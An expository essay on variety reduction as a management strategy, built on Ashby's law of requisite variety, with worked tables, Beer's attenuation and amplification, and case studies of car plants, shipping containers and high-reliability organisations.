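# Variety reduction as a management strategy, and its costs

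## Variety, disturbances and the limits of control

Variety reduction is the practice of making a system easier to control by cutting the number of different situations it can meet. For example, if a city closes a road to everything except automated vehicles, the driving software there no longer has to handle cyclists, pedestrians or human drivers, so a less capable system may do. A railway also reduces variety when it fences its track, as does an office that takes applications on one standard form. The theory behind the strategy comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) proved that the number of different responses a controller can make limits how steady it can hold a result. He called this the law of requisite variety.

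A heated house in winter illustrates all the parts of the theory. The outcome is the room temperature, and the occupants accept anything from 18 to 22 °C. A disturbance is an event that would push the temperature out of that range if nothing responded, such as a freezing night, an open window or an oven left on. The regulator, or controller, is whatever responds to disturbances to keep the outcome acceptable, in this case a thermostat and a boiler. Regulation is defined only once somebody has chosen the acceptable range. Ashby made the point with a mouse chased by a cat. The mouse can end up in many states, and "survival" has an exact meaning only once an observer has specified which of them count as a living mouse.

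The variety of a thing is the number of distinguishable states it can take, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits. Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. If a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) and his wife can tell the sexes apart (1 bit), together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes (4 bits). The count depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each with eight positions, has 64 states, but a distant observer who cannot tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36.

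Robustness is the ability to keep outcomes acceptable over a stated range of disturbances. The house is robust down to −10 °C if the boiler can hold 18 °C on every night no colder than that. Resilience is the ability to absorb an unplanned disturbance and keep functioning or recover. Thick walls that lose heat slowly and a wood stove make the house resilient to a boiler breakdown in January, but a test of how well the thermostat works would not reveal either.

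### Ashby's game

Ashby reduced regulation to a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. D picks a row of a table. R sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where the two cross gives the outcome. His first table is the kindest one possible to R:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

R can always get outcome a by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. R could force b or c just as easily. In the heated house, the rows are the weather and whatever the family is doing, and the columns are the boiler settings. The table is the physics of the building, which the regulator cannot change.

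Somebody who saw only the outcomes of this game, an unbroken string of a's, could not work out which rows D had played. Ashby took this as the mark of good regulation. He suggested choosing between two laboratory water-baths by running both for a day against similar disturbances and comparing their temperature records. The better bath's record would give no clue to the heat or cold that reached it. Regulation in this sense blocks the flow of variety from disturbances to outcomes, and the law quantifies how much variety a given regulator can block.

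### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's proof concerns tables like the next one, which is harder on R. D has six moves and R only three:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | m | n | k |
| **2** | k | m | n |
| **3** | n | k | p |
| **4** | q | q | q |
| **5** | r | s | m |
| **6** | s | p | r |

Assuming that no outcome appears twice in the same column, every change of row changes the outcome if R stays in one column. R therefore has to respond differently to each disturbance to keep the outcome the same.

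Now suppose R forgets about any particular target and just tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. R can get k from row 1 by playing γ, from row 2 by playing α and from row 3 by playing β. That uses up all three columns. Since k cannot appear again in any of them, row 4 must bring a new outcome. In general, an outcome can appear at most once in each column, so with c columns it can take care of at most c rows. With r rows, R needs at least r/c outcomes (rounded up when the division is not exact). In logarithms:

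V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator)

This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". It sets a minimum number of outcomes, which R may not be able to reach. In the six-row table the minimum is 6/3 = 2, but q appears only in row 4, and no single outcome covers the other five rows. R's best play leaves three outcomes: k for the first three rows, q for row 4, and s for rows 5 and 6.

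The same count works for the heated house. Suppose the night can be mild, cold or freezing, the window open or shut, and the oven on or off. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 disturbances, or 3.58 bits. Suppose also that the boiler has three settings, or 1.58 bits, and that at any one setting the twelve situations give twelve different room temperatures. Then at least 12/3 = 4 temperatures will occur over the winter, whichever setting the thermostat selects in each situation. In bits, this minimum is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2. A single steady temperature becomes possible if the boiler has twelve settings, or if it has three and only three of the twelve situations can happen. It is not guaranteed, because the boiler must also have a setting that produces that temperature in each situation.

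Ashby also proved the limit for disturbances that keep coming and differ in how often they come. For this he used entropy, H, Claude Shannon's measure of the average uncertainty about a variable. Write H(D|R) for the uncertainty that remains about D once R is known, and E for the outcome. The assumption about columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): for any fixed move by R, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The joint uncertainty of D and R splits in two ways,

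H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

Putting the larger H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) makes the right-hand side H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint uncertainty of R and E and so cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

The bracket is the amount of information that R's moves carry about D's. A boiler that switches at random among a hundred settings has a large H(R), but H(R|D) is just as large, so the bracket is zero and the switching does not reduce uncertainty about the outcome. For a given H(R), the bracket is largest when H(R|D) is zero, meaning that the disturbance fully determines the response.

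A regulator has to detect disturbances as well as have responses to them, and its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. These orders can carry about 6.3 bits a second. If ships with such controls normally stay safe, then 6.3 bits a second is a rough upper limit on the disturbances they normally face from gusts, traffic and shoals.

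*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and lists requisite variety as one of its four requirements. Variety here includes physical power, but also how often a system can intervene and whether its decision-making will use the power it has. By that standard, if a thermostat only ever selects three of a boiler's twelve settings, only those three count towards the system's variety.

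### When outcomes repeat

In many real situations different disturbances lead to the same result even if the regulator does nothing. Ashby extended the law to cover tables of this kind, in which a column may hold the same outcome more than once:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | d | a |
| **2** | c | b | a |
| **3** | b | c | a |
| **4** | d | b | a |
| **5** | c | a | b |

If R plays α every time, D's five moves produce only three outcomes. The table has absorbed some of the variety with no help from R. When an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, it can take care of up to k × c rows, and the law becomes

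V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator) − log₂ k.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, writes the last term as K and calls it buffering. It also says that a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is false in general because it leaves out K. A bacterium looking for food has only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements, but these are normally enough to move it away from poisons and towards food in a fairly complicated environment.

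The five-row table also shows variety reduction on a small scale. Suppose the target is a. Column γ gives a in rows 1 to 4 and b in row 5, so R has to watch D and switch to β whenever row 5 comes up. In an exercise on a similar table, Ashby asked how R could simplify its play if D never chose row 5. The answer is to play γ every time and stop watching D. Removing one of the five disturbances makes both β and the watching unnecessary. If row 5 does come up later, R will not see it and switch to β, so the outcome will be b.

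### When the regulator is too small

Ashby expected regulators to fall short often, particularly in biology, medicine and economics. He attributed the difficulty to the variety of the disturbances. People tend to blame the size of the system because size is easier to notice, and because a system with more parts can usually go wrong in more ways.

His remedies are easiest to compare in one inequality. Let there be r disturbances, c responses and g acceptable outcomes, and let an outcome appear up to k times in a column. Keeping every outcome acceptable requires at least that

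r ≤ g × c × k.

The house starts with r = 12, c = 3, g = 1 and k = 1, so it fails. Changing any one of the four numbers can correct this.

| Remedy | Number needed | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the standard | g = 4 | Accept four temperatures and buy jumpers |
| Enlarge the regulator | c = 12 | Fit a boiler with twelve settings |
| Add a passive block | k = 4 | Insulate, so that four situations feel like one |
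| Find or make a constraint | r = 3 | Have only three situations that can occur |

Ashby thought lowering the standard was a somewhat trivial solution, though one to keep in mind. He mentioned enlarging the regulator only briefly, because he wanted to discuss cases where that was not an option. He described the passive block in an earlier chapter, using a tortoise's shell, the bark of a tree, a seal's blubber and the human skull as examples. A shell reduces many different blows and bites to the same negligible disturbance of the tissue underneath, without detecting them. He contrasted it with a fencer who wears no armour, who can protect his body just as well but has to read every thrust in order to parry it.

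If none of the remedies is available, the organism dies, which Ashby called an extremely common outcome. In less extreme cases, a regulator with a fixed capacity can choose what to control, but the total amount of control stays the same. For example, an ecologist who cannot control a whole infection may control new outbreaks and let existing ones spread, or fight the viruses and leave the bacteria.

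### Discovered and imposed constraints

The fourth remedy, finding a constraint in the disturbances, interested Ashby most. A constraint, in his sense, is a relation that makes the real variety of a set smaller than its parts would allow. British traffic lights have three lamps, each lit or unlit, so eight combinations are conceivable, but the lights only ever show four. When disturbances obey a constraint, a first estimate of their variety is too high, and a task that looked impossible may be possible. Ashby wrote that discovering such a constraint is the regulator's "only hope" if its capacity cannot grow and the other methods fail.

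Suppose the tenants keep a diary for a winter and find that somebody opens the window whenever the oven is on, and at no other time. The window and oven then count as one variable, so the twelve situations shrink to six. A boiler with three settings can now hold the house to as few as two temperatures instead of four. The tenants noticed an existing pattern but changed nothing in the house.

Finding a constraint can greatly reduce the variety that a regulator must handle. Every law of nature is a constraint because it excludes some conceivable states, such as combinations of position and velocity that no planet will ever have. Anti-aircraft gunners can aim ahead of a plane only because it cannot jump from one point in the sky to another. Repetition is also a constraint. Ashby imagined a water-bath that meets one of three disturbances each minute: a cold draught, sunshine or the immersion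 of a cold object. Over 400 minutes there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 634 bits of variety, and no regulator could hold a separate plan for each. A device with three rules can handle every sequence because the same three disturbances recur and each can be met with the same response every time.

A landlord could instead screw the window shut and remove the oven. That leaves three disturbances, a mild, a cold or a freezing night, for the three settings, so the house can be kept at a single steady temperature. The arithmetic is the same as for a discovered constraint that leaves three situations, but this constraint lasts only as long as someone enforces it, and a tenant with a screwdriver can open the window again.

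Ashby's examples of constraints include both discovered and imposed ones, though he did not separate the two and remarked that constraints resist any simple classification. The orbits of the planets are a discovered constraint, which nobody has to maintain. A school that admits only boys has reduced the variety of the sexes among its pupils from one bit to zero, and it has to keep refusing girls to hold it there. A squad ordered to line up by height has only one permissible arrangement, but the sergeant has to check that the soldiers comply.

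Variety reduction as a strategy means deliberately constraining the disturbances that reach a regulator. The disturbances that the design still allows are the permitted set. Stafford Beer, who brought cybernetics into management, used the wider term "attenuation", which also covers the filtering of reports. Variety reduction differs from the protection a shell gives, which doesn't prevent blows but makes them harmless, although a fence around a railway does a little of both.

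Keeping disturbances out is also a form of regulation, so the law of requisite variety applies to it too. A gate that admits only automated vehicles faces drivers who misread the sign, drivers who ignore it, ambulances, deer and fallen trees. The gatekeeper needs a separate response to each of these that can't be handled like the others. Imposing a constraint therefore moves some of the variety from the vehicle to the gate. This is often worthwhile, since a fence can turn back deer, dogs and children in the same way, while a car has to respond to each differently. Whether it is worthwhile on a given road depends on what the gate costs to maintain and what happens when it fails. A discovered constraint carries a different risk, which is that it never existed and was inferred from too little evidence, such as one winter's diary about a window.

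### What the law leaves out

The law, as Ashby wrote, "owes nothing to experiment". It is a statement about which arrangements of letters fit into a rectangular table, and no new device could overturn it. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, makes the same point in a footnote, describing the law as a mathematical theorem and not a physical law. Such a theorem can show that a plan must fail, but not that it will work, and it gives no help in deciding whether a real situation resembles the table. In the game, R always sees D's move before answering, whereas a driver who comes round a bend at speed may have to act before seeing what is ahead.

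Most of the difficulty in applying the law is in counting disturbances. Two disturbances count as one if the same response can deal with both. Ryan observes in another footnote that the law depends heavily on this convention, which must hold for any real application to be valid. A press photographer with twenty subjects needs twenty camera settings only if the subjects differ in exposure and distance.

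Under this convention, how much a ban simplifies an environment depends on how many distinct responses it makes unnecessary. Banning red cars from a road would remove many distinguishable states but make driving no easier, because drivers respond to red cars as they do to blue ones. Banning bicycles would remove the need for responses specific to bicycles. A list of what a ban excludes therefore doesn't show how much it simplifies the environment.

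The boundary of the regulator is also a matter of choice. Ashby argued that, by his law, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to only one man-power, though people commonly called it total. This follows if the regulator is Hitler alone, but the limit is far higher if the regulator includes the police, the ministries and the party. Ashby left the truth of his claim to be tested in the future, and said its chief virtue was that it was exact.

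The law of requisite variety does not account for severity. A draught under the door and a fire in the chimney each take up one row in the table of disturbances. The entropy form accounts for how often each disturbance occurs, but this gives rare disasters even less weight. An event with a probability of one in a thousand contributes only about 0.01 bits to H(D), whatever damage it does. A manager trying to reduce H(D) with the least effort would therefore deal with the frequent nuisances and do nothing about the rare disaster.

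The law of requisite variety also omits scale, which researchers have since added to the theory. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, define the scale of a behaviour as the number of components that take part in it. They object that the law does not distinguish large-scale impacts, which require a specific response, from fine-scale ones, which a system can deflect without one. *Special Operations Forces* (2016), which applies the theory to military organisation, likewise concludes that good control of a complex environment depends on both variety and scale.

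Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, turn the objection into a stronger law. For each part of a system, they identify the environmental states that require a distinct response from that part. They then measure complexity (variety in bits) separately at each scale. To match its environment, a system must have at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale, not just in total. For example, an army of ants may have more fine-grained complexity than its surroundings but still be unable to move a large object unless the ants coordinate.

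In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's formalism, coordinating a system's parts increases its complexity at larger scales but reduces it at smaller ones, because the complexities at all scales add up to a fixed total. That total depends only on what each part can do by itself. Take two thermostats, each either on or off. If they work independently, the pair has two bits of complexity at the scale of a single room and none at the scale of the whole house. If they always switch together, it has one bit at each scale. The independent pair suits two rooms with unrelated needs, and the linked pair suits two rooms that always grow cold at the same time. Neither pair can do the other's job, although their totals are equal. The paper makes a similar argument about government, that a single national education policy cannot fit towns whose schools need different things, and that towns will do badly if each sets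 its own policy on international trade.

A plan can remove small-scale disturbances and leave large-scale ones. A fence along a road prevents many small, unconnected disturbances, such as dogs and cyclists, that each affect one or two vehicles. It does nothing about an ice storm, which affects all the vehicles at once and requires a coordinated response. A fleet whose cars are each very good at dodging dogs may have no such response. The multiscale law shows this gap, which a single total for the road would hide. Scale in this theory is the number of parts involved, so one child on the road is a small-scale disturbance, however serious the harm.

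## The case for simplifying the environment

Stafford Beer, who worked as production controller of a steelworks, came to think that Ashby's law was as central to management as Newton's laws are to physics. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) wrote that a manager with less variety than the situation they manage must reduce the situation's variety (attenuation), increase the variety of their own responses (amplification), or do both. A furniture shop attenuates if it stops taking special orders, and amplifies if it trains its carpenters to make them. Schwaninger and Ott (2023), in *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?*, trace Beer's name for this work, variety engineering, to his book *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979).

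### Why some variety always goes

Beer's best-known argument for attenuation is a calculation. Each yes-or-no feature of a firm doubles the number of states the firm can be in, so 300 features (a machine runs or doesn't, an order has arrived or hasn't) give 2³⁰⁰ states. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer then asked how many ways a firm could connect what it detects to what it does. Two binary inputs have four possible patterns, as do two binary outputs. A control policy picks one output pattern for each input pattern, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible policies. With n inputs and n outputs, the variety of the policies is n × 2ⁿ bits, which is about 6 × 10⁹² bits for n = 300 (Beer gives 3 × 10⁹², but the difference doesn't affect the argument).

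He compared this with a physical limit proposed by Hans Bremermann, who had used quantum mechanics to argue that a gram of matter can process at most 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. By that limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth could process roughly 10⁹² bits in a billion years. A firm with only 300 things to watch would be small.

The calculation counts every conceivable policy, but a firm needs only one that works. The disturbances themselves have a variety of 300 bits, and if the 300 things don't affect each other, 300 simple rules may be enough. The calculation does rule out finding the best policy by comparing all of them. Beer himself concluded that neither people nor firms can find absolute optima, and that both get by through "chopping down variety on a mammoth scale".

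Beer's example from psychiatry is a better argument that attenuation is unavoidable. He observed that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments. However finely they told patients apart, they ended up sorting them into only as many groups as there were treatments.

Beer generalised the point in *The Heart of Enterprise* as his first principle of organisation. The varieties of managers, operations and environment tend to become equal, and people should design them to do so "with minimum damage to people and to cost". Suppose a benefits office can process 50 applications a day and 80 arrive. Thirty people a day will not get an answer. Without a plan, they will be the ones who give up first, possibly because they are too ill to wait. If the office found that 30 of the 80 applications were annual renewals in which nothing had changed, it could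 abolish the renewals.

Beer argued that reductions in variety will happen anyway, so somebody ought to choose them, but he did not advocate simplicity for its own sake. In *Designing Freedom*, six radio lectures from 1973, he complained that people had little say in how institutions cut variety on their behalf, as when schools reward the one right answer or editors decide what others can read. He also thought that organisations commonly used computers to attenuate variety where they should have amplified it, and vice versa.

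Achterbergh and Vriens point out that Beer's model specifies what an organisation's structure should achieve in terms of variety, but does not focus on how to design that structure.

### Four ways to change an environment

Most methods of simplifying an environment exclude some inputs, standardise others, separate flows that interact, or buffer and schedule arrivals. A warehouse with one loading door and one forklift can use all four.

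Exclusion is the simplest way to reduce variety. If a warehouse refuses chemicals, its staff no longer need protective clothing, special training or a procedure for spills. But somebody at the gate has to recognise chemicals and turn them away.

Some exclusions need less monitoring than others. Schwaninger and Ott describe a factory that takes clean water from a river and discharges dirty water further down. An authority that tries to police the discharge has to anticipate everything the factory might release. It could instead require the factory to draw its water from below its own outlet, so that the factory would be the first to suffer from its pollution, an idea Schwaninger took from Beer. Schwaninger and Ott estimate that this change would reduce the variety facing the authority from practically unlimited to about one, though they present the case as an ideal type that may not suit every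 real factory. The estimate of one is optimistic, because the factory could filter the water it takes in or release something that kills fish without harming its machinery. Still, the authority can inspect the position of two pipes much more easily than the contents of a river.

Standardisation allows the same range of goods but requires them to arrive in the same form. If every supplier uses pallets of one size, the forklift driver can lift tinned soup and garden chairs with the same movement, so they count as one disturbance for the purpose of unloading.

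Separation is useful when two flows interfere with each other. Suppose frozen food and dry goods share a loading door, and each flow can be in any of six states, from no lorries waiting to five. The crew then faces 6 × 6 = 36 combinations and must decide which lorry goes next in each. With a second door and a second crew, each crew has only six states to deal with, or twelve between them. All 36 combinations still occur, but neither crew has to respond to them. A flyover does the same for two roads that used to cross. However, separation requires a second door, and the dry-goods crew may stand idle while frozen lorries queue.

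Scheduling alters when things arrive. Say ten lorries come each day, each takes an hour to unload, and the warehouse is open for ten hours. If every driver picks an hour at random, the lorries will arrive one an hour on only about one day in 2,750. On all the other days there is a queue at some hours and nothing to do at others. Booked slots produce one lorry an hour without changing the lorries or their loads. A buffer, such as a yard where early lorries can wait, deals with drivers who miss their slots. It lets the forklift driver keep unloading one lorry at a time, but the lorry drivers have to wait.

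### Division and subtraction

A change simplifies an environment much more if it removes a whole factor than if it removes a single case. Suppose deliveries to a warehouse vary in the height of the vehicle (three kinds), the packaging (four kinds) and the temperature (frozen or not), and that each combination needs its own way of unloading. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 situations. If the warehouse refuses frozen drums on low vans, 23 are left. If it accepts only pallets, packaging no longer varies and six are left.

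Fixing a whole factor removes far more possibilities than ruling out a single combination, and the difference grows with the number of factors. Schwaninger and Ott describe a catering business with eleven design dimensions, such as product, price level, sales channel and region, and an average of four variants each. That gives 4¹¹, or 4,194,304, possible versions. Fixing four of the dimensions at one variant each divides the number by 256 and leaves 16,384. Removing one unpopular combination would leave 4,194,303. Beer makes a similar point about searching for one person among 500 couples in a dance hall. Learning whether the person is a man or a woman leaves 500 candidates, while ruling out one dancer at random leaves 999.

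Division helps this much only when the factors interact. If the ramp adjusts to the vehicle's height whatever is on board, and the freezer crew handles every kind of packaging the same way, the warehouse starts with only 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 rules. Requiring pallets reduces these to six, which saves three rules rather than eighteen. The same caution applies to the caterer's millions, since delivering to one region instead of four makes little difference to a cook who makes the same soup for all of them. A manager who multiplies factors without checking whether they interact will overestimate both the difficulty of the job and the benefit of simplifying it.

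### Fitting the surroundings to the machine

In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that machines often succeed, without needing to understand anything, because people have fitted the surroundings to them. He calls this enveloping. Engineers use "envelope" for the three-dimensional space within which an industrial robot can work, and Floridi extends the idea to any environment that people arrange around a machine's limited abilities.

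In a conventional robot cell, a fence keeps people out, and a conveyor and a clamp bring each part to the same position, facing the same way. The robot can then repeat one programmed movement thousands of times without recognising the part or looking for obstacles. If the clamp holds a door panel five centimetres out of place, a robot without sensors will weld the wrong spot, because it follows its program and depends on the clamp to position the panel correctly.

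A household dishwasher uses all four methods. A machine that washed up as a person does would have to find a cup in a cluttered sink, judge how dirty it was and hold it without breaking it. A dishwasher just sprays hot water around a closed box. The racks hold the plates where the water can reach them, the door keeps the water out of the kitchen, and the owner leaves out the wooden spoons and waits for a full load.

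The dishwasher also leaves the difficult part of the work to a person, who still has to recognise the wooden spoon, scrape the plates and fit an awkward pan into the rack. Enveloping is worthwhile here because loading the machine takes a few minutes and washing by hand would take longer. Floridi himself worried that people might increasingly adapt their surroundings and habits to the machines because the machines wouldn't work otherwise. His argument explains many past successes, but it doesn't establish that changing the surroundings is cheaper for the next machine. Both of his examples are small enclosures in which one owner controls nearly everything that enters.

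### Product variety in car plants

Car factories offer a test of whether less variety makes an operation work better. For a plant, the sequence of different cars it has to build is a stream of disturbances. Manufacturers had long assumed this variety was expensive.

The largest comparison came from a research programme at MIT. It grew from a master's thesis by John Krafcik covering 38 plants to a survey of 70 plants, belonging to 24 companies in 16 countries, with data from 1989 and 1990 (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012). The longer survey asked about technology, the complexity of the product mix, manufacturing policies, the organisation of work and the treatment of employees, so that researchers could account for these differences.

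MacDuffie, Sethuraman and Fisher (1996), in *Product Variety and Manufacturing Performance*, used these data to relate variety to total labour productivity and to quality as customers perceived it. They distinguished three levels of variety. The fundamental level is the mix of models in a plant, and the peripheral level is the options on individual cars. The intermediate level, parts complexity, includes the number of different wiring harnesses and of engine and gearbox combinations. Variety in general did much less harm than conventional manufacturing wisdom predicted, but parts complexity had a persistent negative effect on productivity. Neither the mix of models nor the options had a comparable effect. The researchers also found partial support for the idea that a plant's production and personnel policies help it to absorb variety.

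The differences a buyer notices are a poor guide to what makes an assembly plant's work harder. A saloon and an estate look very different to a customer, but a plant that has prepared for both may find the switch easy. Two nearly identical wiring harnesses make no difference to the customer, but someone on the line has to pick the right one every time.

The study cannot establish causation because it compares plants that were not assigned variety at random. A company with one excellent plant and one poor one would sensibly send the complicated mix of models to the excellent plant. Variety would then look harmless, or even beneficial, because the plants with the most variety were the best able to cope. The same bias would make the estimate understate how much parts complexity reduces productivity. But a badly run company might have both too many parts and low productivity, and cutting the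 parts alone would then achieve less than the comparison suggests. Controls for technology and work organisation reduce these problems but can't remove the effects of differences that the survey did not measure.

*The Impact of Product Variety on Automobile Assembly Operations* (Fisher and Ittner, 1999) avoids comparing companies by using records from only one plant, the General Motors plant in Wilmington, Delaware, along with simulations of a more general assembly line. The plant used significantly more total labour hours per car when the amount of optional equipment varied more from day to day, but the average amount of optional equipment per car had no such effect. So a plant can staff for well-equipped cars if it builds them every day, but it has trouble with a workload that keeps changing.

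Direct assembly labour, however, did not rise significantly in the short run. Fisher and Ittner found that this was because workstations with more variable options already had more spare labour. The plant was paying for variety all the time, through workers who had slack on the easier cars, so the cost did not show up on difficult days. This slack was a buffer, like the one in the warehouse yard. In the simulations, selling options in bundles reduced the slack a line needed. Random variation in task times did more damage than product variety, which suggests that a manager might do better to fix an unreliable tool than to stop offering a sunroof.

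Unlike the international study, the Wilmington study follows one plant over time, which rules out differences between companies. But other things in the plant may have changed on the same days as the options, and one American factory may not resemble the rest. The simulations can isolate the effect of variety completely, but only on an assembly line that behaves as their designers assumed. The two studies agree on the limited conclusion that some kinds of variety are expensive while others cost almost nothing, and that cutting models indiscriminately could lose sales while saving very little labour.

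### The shipping container

The shipping container is probably the most famous case of standardisation. Before it, dockers handled sacks, barrels, crates and machinery piece by piece, and how they stowed one item affected where the next could go. Containers have standard outer dimensions and corner fittings, so one crane can lift a container of shoes and a container of engine parts in the same way. Containers can also move between ships, lorries and railway wagons without being unpacked.

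The shipping container's effect on world trade is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the same decades, such as falling tariffs and rising incomes, though many historians credited it with transforming trade. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) uses a large set of product-level trade flows from 1962 to 1990. It combines differences in when countries opened their first container facilities with differences in whether products fit into containers.

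To see the logic, suppose two countries both have container ports by 1970, and trade in shoes between them then rises sharply. General prosperity could explain the rise, but less convincingly if trade in shoes rises much more than trade in a product that doesn't fit in a container, and if shoe trade shows no such jump between countries that still lack container ports. Bernhofen and colleagues estimated that containerisation had large effects on trade, both at adoption and cumulatively over later years, and concluded that the evidence supported the view that it was a driver of globalisation.

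This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of car plants at one moment, because it tracks changes over time and compares products that containers should affect differently. But governments may have chosen when to build container ports based on expected growth in the trade of manufactured goods, which are the kind that fit in containers. In that case, part of the growth would have happened anyway.

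Such an estimate also covers more than the container itself. A country that adopted the container acquired new cranes, deeper harbours, different ships, and new arrangements with railways and dockworkers. Bernhofen and colleagues note that historical accounts describe containerisation as setting off complementary changes in technology and organisation. The estimate therefore can't show how much of the gain would have followed from agreeing on the size of a box alone. This matters for anyone considering standardisation elsewhere, because a standard box is worth little at a port that still unloads it by hand.

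### Keeping choice while cutting parts

One objection to simplifying is that customers often want variety. A car plant that builds one model in one colour is easy to run but may not find enough buyers. If ten options are independently available, customers can order 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different cars. Grouping the options into three bundles, each of which a customer takes or leaves, cuts that number to eight. The line becomes easier to staff, but a buyer who wants heated seats may have to pay for a sunroof as well. Schwaninger and Ott think some loss of this sort is healthy, because they regard a company that tries to offer anything to anybody as doomed.

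Modular design can reduce the variety of parts without reducing the variety of products. A modular product consists of units that connect through standard interfaces, so a designer can change one unit without redesigning the others. Suppose a carmaker offers five bodies, four engines and six interiors. If every engine and interior fits every body, the plant needs 5 + 4 + 6 = 15 kinds of unit to build 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 different cars. If each interior must be made separately for each body, the plant needs 30 kinds of interior, and 39 kinds of unit in total, to offer customers the same 120 cars.

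This fits with the finding that parts complexity, rather than the mix of models, was the persistent cost in car plants. In the 1990s, carmakers were already consolidating development and production while trying to keep their cars different enough in style to satisfy buyers. The shipping container works the same way, with a standard exterior that lets the shipper put almost anything inside.

Interfaces also have drawbacks. In the wiring example, if ten optional electrical features each need their own wires, and the plant fits only the wires that a given car will use, it may need up to 1,024 different harnesses. One harness with all the wires would serve every car, and nobody could pick the wrong one. But the buyer of the plainest model would pay for unused copper wire and carry it for the life of the car. Whether the universal harness is cheaper depends on the price of the wire and on how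 often assembly workers make mistakes.

An interface also restricts choice to the things that fit it, a limit that the count of 120 cars does not show. A customer who wants a sixth body too low for any of the four engines cannot have one unless the company changes the interface, which may mean redesigning units that already worked well. Similarly, a shipper can send shoes, engine parts or frozen fish in a standard container, but a fifty-metre turbine blade still needs a special ship and a crew that knows how to load it.

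## The case for enlarging the controller

A shipping company that equips itself to carry fifty-metre turbine blades can win customers whom a container line turns away. This strategy, which Beer called amplification, gives the regulator more responses and leaves the disturbances as they are, the opposite of variety reduction. *Value, Variety and Viability* (2011) gives the example of Rolls-Royce's "power-by-the-hour" contracts, under which customers pay for hours of engine use. A manufacturer that sells hours of power has to cope with desert dust and poor maintenance, which it could leave to the airline if it sold the engine outright.

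### Why animals take in more variety than they need

Ashby noticed an apparent paradox in his theory. A species survives because its members stop disturbances before they reach the genes. Yet higher animals have sensitive skins, responsive nervous systems and often an instinct for play or curiosity, all of which bring in more variety than the animal needs at the time. Ashby asked whether animals would survive better by avoiding the extra variety.

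Ashby answered that variety reaches an animal in two forms. Some of it threatens the animal directly, as a fox threatens a hare, and the animal must block it. The rest arrives as information, such as the sound of the fox in the grass, which the hare can use to choose a response that blocks the direct threat. Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator can reduce uncertainty about the outcome by no more than the amount of information its moves carry about the disturbance. Ashby concluded that animals should take in as much of this useful variety as possible, "if the regulator can be provided".

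One of his exercises shows why that proviso matters. An insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second, so reporting them takes at most ten bits a second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres that each carry twenty bits a second, giving a total of 2,000, far more than the insect needs. But the ten dangers can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If each combination required its own response, an insect with only two responses would gain little from its eyesight.

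Avoiding variety therefore means losing the chance to learn from it. A hare that never leaves its burrow meets no foxes, but it also never learns what a fox sounds like. Exposure helps only if it comes early enough, and in a mild enough form, for the hare to survive and use what it learns.

### Operators as varied as the hazards

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick applied the same reasoning to accidents in a 1987 article, which the American health agency AHRQ summarises on PSNet in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019). Weick argued that as organisations and their technologies become more complex and more prone to accidents, the people in them must become more complex to match. Drawing on air traffic control and NASA, he recommended better communication, more delegation and regular storytelling about the system, so that people learn how it can go wrong and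 what to do when it does.

Weick later suggested why the responses available to a team affect what it notices. In Coutu's interview *Sense and Reliability* (2003), he described how American doctors came to recognise child abuse. Paediatricians and radiologists would not consider that parents might be injuring their children, because they didn't know what to do about it. When a group in Boulder, Colorado, added social workers, who could arrange protective services, the doctors were able to recognise the abuse. In Ashby's game, R always sees D's move, whatever responses R has. If Weick is right, a real regulator with too few responses may overlook the disturbances it can't answer, and so underestimate how many it faces.

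Weick and other researchers studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which run dangerous operations with unusually few accidents. Psych Safety's summary of a 1999 paper by Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld links one of their habits, a reluctance to simplify, to requisite variety. These organisations keep people who analyse problems in different ways, and they do not settle early on one interpretation. Weick gave the example of nuclear workers who have to shut down an air supply. Instead of relying on the blueprints, they check the system for valves and pipes added since the blueprints were drawn.

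Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes another habit, in which staff practise combining familiar actions in new ways and so become good at improvising. This adds variety without requiring them to learn new actions. A crew that knows ten actions can form 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 sequences of three different actions, although many will be useless. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) argues that human operators can add the flexibility that resilience requires without making a system less reliable, though this presumably holds only for operators who stay in practice.

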